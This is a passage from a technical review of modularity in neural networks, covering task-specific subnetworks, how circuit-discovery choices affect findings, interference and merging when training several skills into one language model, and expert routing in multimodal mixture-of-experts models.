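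The researchers also combined the subnetworks in a new way, without retraining either, by feeding the output of the a + b subnetwork into the ab subnetwork to calculate a(a + b). At the two strongest penalties shown, the combination was at least as accurate as the full network. The subnetworks therefore perform reusable calculations, although the researchers had to decide how to connect them.

The researchers roughly estimated that training five specialised networks took 4.8 times as much compute as training the joint network and extracting its five subnetworks. For tasks this closely related, joint training may be a compute-efficient way to obtain specialised models.

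Shi and colleagues found similar rule-specific subnetworks in 23 runs of a tiny two-layer transformer. They didn't report varying the penalty in the transformer, so their causal evidence comes only from the simpler networks. The separate outputs also encourage the last layers to specialise, whereas a language model uses the same output vocabulary for every task.

Sparsity is unlikely to be the main explanation for the divisions in large language models, because the weight decay they usually use resembles the penalty with γ = 2. In some of Howe and Wingate's models, weight decay even seemed to do the opposite and help copies of English merge. A preference for solutions that need less weight overall may explain both results, since a model can save weight by merging duplicates and by removing connections between unrelated calculations.

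## Counting heads, neurons or directions

Experiments so far have located subnetworks in different units. For example, Chawla and colleagues compared directions for two board games, while Han and colleagues compared neurons for different kinds of reasoning. The choice of unit can determine the result. In the language models that Li and Subramani studied, different tasks seem to share most of one circuit when the units are attention heads and MLP blocks (all the MLP neurons in a layer), but have mostly separate circuits when the units are single neurons. In some other networks, tasks that look inseparable at the level of single neurons use separate directions.

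### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should be consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that the task depends on that circuit more than on other tasks' circuits. They measured both properties in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, two sets of science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and indirect object identification. In the last task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient.

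For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part by attribution and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the parts that they kept in at least half of the examples. They then calculated

reuse = average of (parts of the example's circuit that are also in the task's circuit) / (parts in the example's circuit)

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit)

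They used two attribution methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, as Nikankin and colleagues did, and RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that follows different rules through the network's nonlinear steps. The "extra harm" column shows how much more accuracy the model lost without the circuit than without random parts, as a share of its original accuracy:

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Extra harm | Specificity gap |
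|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Head and block circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. Even 3.9% reuse is more than chance would produce, because a randomly chosen part would almost never appear in half of 1,000 examples.

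Reuse may be low partly because examples of one task differ in content. Li and Subramani found a sign of this in Gemma 2 2B using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In indirect object identification, removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. Ablating the shared neurons also left accuracy on this task unchanged.

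The features were about as specific as neurons, although their circuits had only a tenth as many parts. But their average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3%, which was higher than the 9.4% for neurons but far below the figure for heads and blocks, which was at least 91% on every task.

### Why whole blocks look shared

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 parts, and EAP-IG picks MLP blocks for nearly all of them. If all 24 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 22, a Jaccard overlap of at least 22/26, or about 0.85. Two unrelated tasks would therefore seem to share a circuit whatever happened inside the blocks. In one of the Gemma models, the circuits for logic and for indirect object identification were identical.

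Each of these blocks contains 9,216 neurons, enough to hold separate subnetworks. Li and Subramani found that the neuron overlap between tasks was at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. A researcher who counted blocks would report one shared network even if French and English used different neurons within those blocks.

The other models have more heads, so their circuits can include more than MLP blocks. Even so, all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of the heads sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another mostly attended to the body of the prompt, including the digits in the addition task and the names in indirect object identification. These look like general-purpose parts that any task would need.

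Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that parts needed for every task would produce the same overlap. To find out whether two tasks share parts that unrelated tasks don't use, researchers also have to compare them with unrelated tasks.

Larger units, such as heads and blocks, can still reveal some separation. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and ablated only the heads and blocks that the addition circuit did not share with the other circuit in the pair. This removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other five tasks. For those five tasks, ablating the parts that the two circuits shared reduced accuracy the most.

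### Separate directions in the same neurons

Neurons may also be the wrong unit. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels at which a network could keep two functions apart:

- **Separate neurons.** Each function has its own neurons.
- **Separate subspaces after a rotation.** The functions share neurons but use directions at right angles to each other.
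- **Separate subspaces after a bounded linear map.** The directions need not be at right angles, but the map that separates them may not stretch some directions too much more than others.

At every level, the method multiplies the activations by a matrix Q and divides the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. At the level of separate neurons, Q can only reorder the neurons. At the next level it can also rotate or reflect the activations, and at the last it can also stretch and shear them, so each level includes the one before it.

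A network with two neurons shows why the level matters. Suppose it stores a number a for one function and a number b for another, as follows:

neuron 1 = (a − b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a + b)/√2

Both neurons depend on both numbers. If a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are about 1.41 and 2.83. The rest of the network recovers the numbers by turning the activations back through 45 degrees:

a = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2

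b = (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2

Setting neuron 1 to zero changes both answers to 2, and setting neuron 2 to zero also damages both functions. An experimenter who only ablated neurons would conclude that the functions are inseparable. Removing the direction for a instead changes the activations to −0.71 and 0.71. The network then recovers a = 0 and b = 1, so it has lost one function and kept the other intact.

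Rotation preserves angles, so it can't separate two functions whose directions are 60 degrees apart. A linear map can. If neuron 1 = a + 0.5b and neuron 2 = 0.87b, then b = neuron 2/0.87 and a = neuron 1 − 0.5b. This map stretches one direction about 1.7 times as much as another. If the two directions were one degree apart, the ratio would be about 115, and small errors in the activations would become large errors in a and b. This is a good reason to limit how unevenly the map can stretch.

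### Double dissociation

Saha and colleagues test for separation with **double dissociation**, a standard of evidence from the study of brain damage. Damage to one part must impair function A and spare function B, and damage to another part must do the reverse. One half of this pattern is not enough, because function A might just be more fragile. Their score is

score = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two unintended losses)

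with negative values counted as zero. In one of their experiments, small networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus:

| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Since guessing gives 50%, the highest score we can expect here is about 0.37. Removing the remainder harmed both functions equally, so the network has some shared machinery as well as separate subspaces.

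Only the bounded linear map produced this separation; reordering or rotating the neurons gave scores near zero. Saha and colleagues also identified the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal. It explained 77% of the variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Their main experiment used networks of 256 neurons that had each learned 11 tasks. They compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained one type of network with the tanh activation function, which limits each neuron's output to between −1 and 1, and another with softplus, whose output is never negative:

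| Level | Tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Separate subspaces after a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Separate subspaces after a bounded linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Counting neurons completely misses the separation in the tanh networks. The softplus networks learned the same tasks but separated them by neuron, so the activation function seems to affect which unit of analysis reveals the structure. The small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 shows that the search is imperfect, because the bounded linear maps include every rotation, so the best map can't be worse than the best rotation.

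All these networks are tiny, and they are recurrent networks, which update one set of activations step by step, not transformers. They show that separate subspaces can exist in shared neurons, but not that large language models organise their training data this way.

### The evidence from transformers

Saha and colleagues also studied pretrained image and language models, including transformers, but without causal tests. They call these results ablations in their abstract, although the experiments measure which items lie close together in each subspace. They acknowledge that a next step is to test how removing a subspace affects the models' behaviour.

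For language, a trained matrix produces one subspace in which paraphrases lie close together and another in which sentences with the same grammatical structure do. Each subspace was tested by finding the nearest neighbours of new sentences. In Pythia 410M with a bounded linear map, the meaning subspace was 94% worse than the grammar subspace at finding a sentence with the same grammar, and the grammar subspace was 66% worse than the meaning subspace at finding a paraphrase. When the method could only reorder coordinates, these differences were 33% and 16% respectively.

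Image models gave similar results for content and artistic style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. With reordering alone, the ratio was 1.1. The ResNet models, which are not transformers, showed little separation of style at any level.

Like a successful probe, these experiments show that the two kinds of information are arranged differently, but the model might still process them with the same components. The results also don't contradict Li and Subramani's finding of specific neurons, because the coordinates here are taken from a layer's output, averaged over all the words in a sentence, and are not individual MLP neurons.

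### What a claim of separate subnetworks must specify

A claim that a model has separate subnetworks means little unless it is reported with the unit counted (heads, neurons or directions), the threshold, the discovery method, the chance baseline and the causal test.

The thresholds affect both consistency and specificity. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. When they required a neuron to appear in 85% of examples instead of half, reuse fell to nearly zero.

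The discovery method can affect which parts a circuit contains more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. One reason is that the methods tend to select different kinds of parts. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, attention heads made up 5% of the EAP-IG circuit and 81% of the RelP circuit. The neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped even less, at 0.16.

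The circuit a method finds also depends on the choice of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG can find different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same source, and that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes such instability to three causes: scores vary between inputs, they are averaged over a limited number of examples, and a cut-off means that small differences in score can change which parts of the model are included in the circuit. A method with more accurate scores would still be affected by the limited number of examples and the cut-off.

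Researchers therefore need a baseline for agreement as well as one for chance. Suppose circuits for French and English overlap by 0.35. If two circuits from different samples of French text overlap by only 0.40, the lower figure is weak evidence that the languages use separate circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight choices, including the prompts, the threshold and the type of ablation. On its measure of instability, circuits scored 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Circuits therefore contain real information, but they depend heavily on how researchers look for them.

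A fair random baseline is sometimes impossible. Li and Subramani drew their random parts from outside the circuit and tried to match the circuit's mix of heads and blocks. But the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the comparison. Ablating such a circuit may do more harm only because it removes nearly every MLP block. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which compares circuits with one another.

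Finally, the causal test has to match the claim. Ablation can show that a part is necessary, and double dissociation can show that two functions depend on different parts. Neither test shows that the parts compute different things, since circuits for pictures and text can share few components and still work when researchers swap them.

### Whether a flexible search finds separation too easily

A search over directions has far more options than a search over neurons, so it could find a separation that the network doesn't use, and almost certainly will if the search is unlimited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm for the same task. They also trained non-linear maps between language models and an algorithm for indirect object identification,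 then tested whether changing the algorithm's variables through the map changed the models' answers as predicted. The match was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

A linear search can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a subspace can alter a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A two-neuron example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 in neuron 1 and not at all in neuron 2, and the output depends only on neuron 2. Copying both activations from one input to the other has no effect on the output. But copying only the part of the difference along the diagonal raises both neurons by 0.5, so the output changes by 0.5. The diagonal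 direction appears to control the output, although the network never uses it to distinguish these inputs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that searches which reward a large effect tend to select such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the final activations shifted the model's classification of film reviews three times as much as copying those activations in full. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training objective to match the effect of the full copy. They suggest comparing any learned subspace with the full copy.

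To guard against this problem, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that each subspace contained enough information for its task, without directly rewarding the damage from ablation, and tested the ablations on new trials. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average in this check, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the networks with 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

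This is good evidence that their search doesn't create separation from nothing, at least in the recurrent networks. The size of the scores is less certain, because Saha and colleagues saved several versions of each map during training and kept the one that did best on a rough measure of dissociation. Some of their maps for image models also stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so the maps' flexibility was only weakly limited. Running the same search on untrained networks, as Sutter and colleagues did, would show how much separation it can find without any learning.

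## Mathematics, code and writing trained into one model

During training, a change to a model's weights that improves its performance on one dataset can worsen it on another. Developers face this problem after pretraining, when they train a language model further in skills such as mathematics and programming. They can train one model on all the skills together, add the skills one at a time, or train a separate model for each skill and merge the models.

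### Gradient conflict

Suppose a model trains on datasets A and B with equal weight. The gradient g_A lists how quickly the loss on A rises as each weight increases. A joint training step of size η changes the weights by −η(g_A + g_B). For a small step, the change in A's loss is roughly the product of g_A and the change in the weights, an approximation that *Recon* (2023) uses to define interference between tasks:

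change in A's loss ≈ −η(‖g_A‖² + g_A · g_B)

The first term is the improvement from A's own gradient, and the second is the effect of B's. If g_A · g_B is positive, training on B helps with A. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and A improves more slowly. If it is below −‖g_A‖², the loss on A rises.

For example, let g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−1.6, 1.2), so ‖g_A‖² = 1, ‖g_B‖² = 4 and g_A · g_B = −1.6. A's loss rises by 0.6η, while B's falls by 2.4η. The total loss still falls, so ordinary training takes this step. The dataset with the smaller gradient is more vulnerable to such an increase, and a dataset's gradient is usually small once the model has learned it well.

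Suppose A depends only on the first weight and B only on the second, so that g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (0, 2). Their dot product is zero, so training on B neither harms nor helps A. Separate subnetworks therefore prevent both interference and transfer.

However, a dot product of zero does not prove that the datasets use separate weights. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a dot product of zero, although both datasets use both weights. The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second, so the two terms cancel.

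*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposes removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the first example, A's loss would then fall by 0.36η and B's by 1.44η. Routing datasets to different experts is another way to reduce conflict between their gradients.

The number of gradient conflicts may be a poor guide to the final model, though. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that it did not correlate well with performance. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large language models, where the gradients of different tasks mostly point in similar directions or are nearly at right angles.

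### Adding four skills to one model

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found serious interference even though the overall gradients hardly conflicted. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The four domains were mathematics, code, academic question answering and creative writing. Ding and colleagues trained a specialist in each domain, a joint model, and a model that learned the domains in the order code, mathematics, questions, writing:

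| Model | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Each domain's specialist | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 |
| Joint training | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 |
| Sequence, after mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Sequence, after writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| Sequence, then more mathematics | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 |

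The sequential model lost 8.8 points in mathematics after learning it, 6.6 of them during the question-answering stage, when it was already good at mathematics. The same kind of data helped the question-answering specialist, which started out weak at mathematics. Its score on the mathematics tests rose from 43.2 to 55.3, although it had no mathematics training at this stage.

The specialists differed little from the original model, with between 77% and 89% of each one's weights changing by less than 0.0000001. Ding and colleagues also compared the 10% of neurons in each layer that changed most in each specialist. The Jaccard overlap between any two specialists' sets was below 0.19, versus about 0.05 for random sets of the same size.

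The domains overlapped more in the neurons they used. Among the most active 10% of neurons, the overlap was 0.515 between mathematics and question answering, and 0.26 to 0.30 between writing and the other domains. Question-answering training may therefore have harmed performance on mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics uses, even where mathematics training had barely changed them.

The low overlap in changes is weak evidence that the skills need different neurons. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that started from the same weights and learned mathematics independently by reinforcement learning. Their changes were nearly at right angles in almost every layer, although both models had learned the same skill. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so their results don't show how much two of their mathematics specialists would overlap.

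During joint training, the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost at right angles. However, they consistently conflicted in some attention and MLP blocks and consistently agreed in others, just as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but agree in one coordinate and conflict in the other. The specialists' changes showed a similar pattern. In neurons that both specialists in a pair had changed heavily, the code and mathematics changes mostly pointed the same way, while the mathematics and question-answering changes opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21.

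### Damage without a conflicting gradient

The estimate based on gradients covers only one small step. If later training changes the weights by a total of δ, the change in A's loss is

g_A · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, averaged along the path. When the model has just finished learning A, g_A is close to zero and the second term can dominate. Suppose A's loss is ½(100x² + y²) and the model is at the minimum, where x and y are zero. Changing x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, but changing y by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. A small change can therefore do a lot of damage if it happens to be in a sensitive direction.

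Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the curvature of the mathematics loss along the changes they suspected were harmful. Just after mathematics training, the curvature was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along comparable random directions. By the end of question-answering training, it had become negative, so the measurements only partly support the explanation.

### Repairing the damage

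A little more mathematics training restored the mathematics score to 66.0 and changed the other scores by less than a point. The resulting model was within 1.7 points of the specialist in every domain, so one set of weights can perform almost as well in all four domains as four separate models. The quick recovery suggests that the later training had disrupted the model's mathematical ability without erasing it.

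The second repair required no training. Ding and colleagues looked for neurons active in both domains that question-answering training had changed a lot, against the direction of the earlier mathematics training. They reset these neurons' weights to their values from before the question-answering stage. Restoring 1.3% of neurons recovered 20% of the lost accuracy, while restoring random neurons recovered none. Restoring 9.8% of neurons and attention units recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

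This is good causal evidence that much of the damage is in a small part of the model, although Ding and colleagues report no random comparison for the larger repair. It is weaker evidence about conflict in individual neurons, because choosing neurons by activity alone worked as well as the full method when the number restored in each layer stayed the same. The choice of layers may matter more. The damage was much smaller in a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which lost 0.6 points in mathematics.

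### The order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, systematically varied the order of the training domains. They trained the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has had only pretraining, on 5,000 examples per domain. When trained on mathematics and then science, the model scored 83% on mathematics and 41% on science. In the reverse order, it scored 78% on mathematics and 25% on science, which is no better than guessing because the science questions have four options. Specialists trained on one domain each scored 83% on mathematics and 38% on science.

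When the three domains were trained one after another, the average score ranged from 70% for logic, then mathematics, then science to 56% for science, then mathematics, then logic. Joint training averaged 72%. It gave the highest scores on science and logic, but the best sequence scored higher on mathematics (84% against 80%). The joint model also beat the logic specialist by 7 points.

Transfer between subjects was also uneven. Training on science, logic or puzzles alone raised mathematics accuracy by 18 to 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from mathematics training. But logic accuracy rose by 77 points after logic training and by only 4 to 13 after training on anything else. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any reasoning practice could help it use what it had learned. Some of the improvement may come from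 learning to present answers properly, because the model scored only 8% to 11% on the science test before this training, well below the score expected from random guessing.

Yang and colleagues do not explain why the order of training matters, and studies disagree about which order does harm. In their experiments, training on mathematics after science harmed science performance, while training on science after mathematics left mathematics intact. Ding and colleagues found the reverse with academic questions. Training on these after mathematics harmed mathematics performance, while training on mathematics second left performance on the academic questions intact. The best order probably depends on the starting model and the exact data as well as the subjects.

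### Merging specialists

Weight merging avoids the choice of order. According to *SMAT* (2026), it combines the changes from specialists that share a pretrained starting point, without training them jointly:

merged weights = θ₀ + α Σ_k (θ_k − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting model, θ_k is specialist k, and α sets how strongly to apply the changes. With n specialists and α = 1/n, the formula gives the plain average of their weights. The shared starting model matters because models that start from different random weights can represent the same information in different directions, so averaging them would combine unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model tend to lie in a connected region of low loss, as *USA* (2026) explains, so weights between theirs often work too.

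*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares merging specialist models with joint training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists and one joint model. They merged the specialists with several methods, including TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts where specialists move the same weight in opposite directions. They also tried distillation, in which one model attempts the tasks and learns to imitate all five specialists on those attempts.

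| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Joint model | TIES merge | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Using tools (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
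| Average of nine tests | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |

All three general-purpose models did slightly better on average than the five specialists on their own subjects, though they did worse in coding. Joint training took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train the specialists and distil them. A plain average of the specialists' weights scored only 53.7, perhaps because averaging shrinks each specialist's changes to a fifth of their size.

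The results for individual problems are more mixed. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. They report that the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 16 problems, worse on 11 and the same on 3, but their list of scores shows 12 better, 9 worse and 9 the same. Four problems account for most of the gains, and without them the joint model would have done worse than the specialist. Joint training seems to change which problems the model can solve more than it raises accuracy across all problems.

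Other results are less favourable to joint training. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following when trained on four domains together than on each separately. Even in *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training damaged an ability that the main tests don't measure. When the researchers asked models to judge whether their own reasoning supported a correct answer, the joint model scored 58.1, compared with 82.3 for merged weights and 83.3 before reinforcement learning.

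Some developers therefore train specialist models and merge them. ServiceNow's *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes interference between skills, but also transfer, such as mathematics training that improved coding. To keep some of the transfer, ServiceNow gave its specialists a common core of data and varied the rest. It averaged a balanced model and a mathematics model in equal parts, then alternated reinforcement learning with further merging. The final model combined three versions, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%, to balance better tool use against slightly better mathematics. ServiceNow reports that training specialists and merging them during fine-tuning improved results by more than 7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics test and more than 5% on a test of tool use.

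Merging also works at a much larger scale. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five specialists by reinforcement learning for its 375-billion-parameter model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that merging them took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. The team then fine-tuned the merged model to fill the remaining gaps.

### What merging reveals about where skills are stored

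If training the specialists had changed the same weights in incompatible ways, adding those changes should have destroyed the new skills. Successful merging suggests that the changes mostly point the same way or lie in directions that don't interfere with one another. It doesn't show that each skill has its own subnetwork, because every specialist also relies on the model it started from.

The weights give some evidence of sharing. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training changed about 30% of the weights in each specialist, and the overlap between specialists was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 for random sets of weights. Where the changes overlapped, they pointed in slightly similar directions, especially for mathematics, coding and science. But the overlap was almost the same for every pair of domains, however different, so it may mostly reflect which weights are easy to change.

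Merging can fail even when the models' changes are nearly perpendicular. When Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, every standard method produced a model that scored below the average of the two originals. Models trained on worked examples improved when merged. The results may differ from those in *To Mix or To Merge* because that paper's specialists shared one training recipe, while Wu and colleagues merged models from independent projects.

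### The Stem Cell Hypothesis

An earlier explanation of interference focused on attention heads. In *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, He and Choi (2021) trained BERT on five language tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, two kinds of grammatical parsing, and identifying who did what to whom. The model trained on all five tasks did slightly worse on each one than a model trained on that task alone, by 0.07 to 0.63 points.

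He and Choi then trained the models to use as few heads as possible. Each single-task model needed only about half of its heads, and the models for different tasks used mostly the same ones, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between their patterns of use. The researchers compared these heads to stem cells, proposing that the heads can specialise in any one of many tasks but that joint training can't make them serve very different tasks well.

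The newer evidence supports the idea that tasks compete for shared parts of a model, since mathematics and question answering use many of the same neurons and can interfere. But the claim that shared parts can't serve different tasks well now looks too strong. Ding and colleagues' repaired model nearly matched all four specialists, and the joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* slightly outperformed its specialists on average. These models are much larger than BERT, which may leave more room for different skills. Whole heads may also be too large a unit to show whether tasks conflict, since two tasks can use different directions within the same head.

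## Text and images in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models can reduce competition for shared parts by sending different kinds of data to different experts. Counts of the router's choices show that, in several models, it sends many experts mostly text or mostly images. This is only limited evidence of separate subnetworks, since one model kept working normally without any of its image-only experts.

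### How routing works

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer usually keeps the shared attention heads but replaces the MLP with N experts, each of which is an MLP with its own weights. Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, describe the usual steps. The router is a matrix W with one row for each expert. It multiplies the token's activation x by W and turns the N results into probabilities:

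p = softmax(Wx)

The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and ignores the rest. In a common version, it rescales the k probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to weight the experts' outputs:

output = Σ_i (p_i / Σ_j p_j) E_i(x)

Both sums cover only the chosen experts, and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. Only the first two experts run, with weights 0.625 and 0.375. A model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, has about 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion per token.

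Only the experts chosen for a token learn from it. An expert that starts out slightly better with image patches may therefore receive more of them and improve further. This feedback could leave a few experts with most of the tokens, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts.

This loss encourages equal use of the experts but doesn't specify which tokens each one should receive. If half the tokens are text and half are images, eight experts can have equal loads when four take only text and four take only images, or when all eight take both. The outcome depends on the data and the training. Researchers can see such a division directly in the router's choices, whereas in a dense model, where every token uses all the weights, they have to infer it from attribution or ablation. The router's choices don't show whether the attention heads are also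 divided.

### Early and late layers

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, studied models trained on text and images from the start. Image patches entered through a single linear layer, with no separate image encoder. The mixture-of-experts model whose routing they examined had eight experts per layer, one of which processed each token, and about 1 billion active parameters. After training it on 300 billion tokens, they gave each layer a specialisation score:

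score = average over experts of [1 − H(q)]

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where q is the proportion of an expert's tokens that are text. The score is 0 if every expert receives an even mixture and 1 if each receives only one modality. An expert that gets 75% of its tokens from one modality contributes 0.19, and one that gets 90% contributes 0.53.

Specialisation was high in the early layers, fell towards the middle and rose again in the last layers. Shukor and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more abstract features that suit both text and images. This resembles the account of multilingual models in which the early layers map different languages into a shared space and the last layers map back to a particular language.

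Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, examined a larger model with 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active. Each layer had 256 experts, and each token used 16. They trained it on 1 trillion tokens, half of them text and most of the rest video and captioned images. For each expert, they then calculated

S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image)

where R_text and R_image are the rates at which the router selected the expert for new text and new images. An expert counted as a text expert if S was above 0.5, which means that the router selected it more than three times as often for text. Below −0.5 it was a vision expert, and in between it was multimodal.

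Text experts dominated the early layers, while vision and multimodal experts became more common with depth. Text experts also outnumbered vision experts overall, despite the load-balancing loss. Tong and colleagues explain this by their finding that language benefits more from extra parameters and vision more from extra data. Human choices played a small part in the division, since the design listed in the appendix includes one modality-specific expert.

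In both studies, early layers are specialised, but the results for the last layers seem to conflict. Part of the conflict comes from the different measures used. Shukor and colleagues' score treats text and vision experts alike, so an increase in vision experts could raise it. The increase in multimodal experts is harder to reconcile with their results.

The models' inputs and outputs may explain the rest. Tong and colleagues passed images through SigLIP 2, a frozen pretrained encoder, so the early layers may have had little visual processing left to do. Shukor and colleagues' model started from raw image patches. It also produced only text, so only the text tokens had to become predictions in its last layers, whereas Tong and colleagues' model generated images as well. Neither team varied these features separately, so this explanation is untested.

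Tong and colleagues found little further division within vision. Mostly the same experts were active when the model described images as when it generated them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. The model also used mostly the same experts throughout image generation, which starts from noise and removes it in steps.

### Does the number of experts explain the split?

In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared three released models: Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B. They gave each model 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens, then calculated what share of each expert's activations came from text. Experts with no preference would cluster around 50%.

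Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL instead had two distinct groups of experts. In Qwen3-VL, one peak was at 0% to 5% text, with 462 experts, and the other was at 60% to 65%, with 433. Many experts were therefore almost exclusively visual, but the typical text-leaning expert still processed many image patches. A statistical test gave stronger evidence of more than one peak for Gemma 4 than for Qwen3-VL. Kimi-VL had mostly neutral experts.

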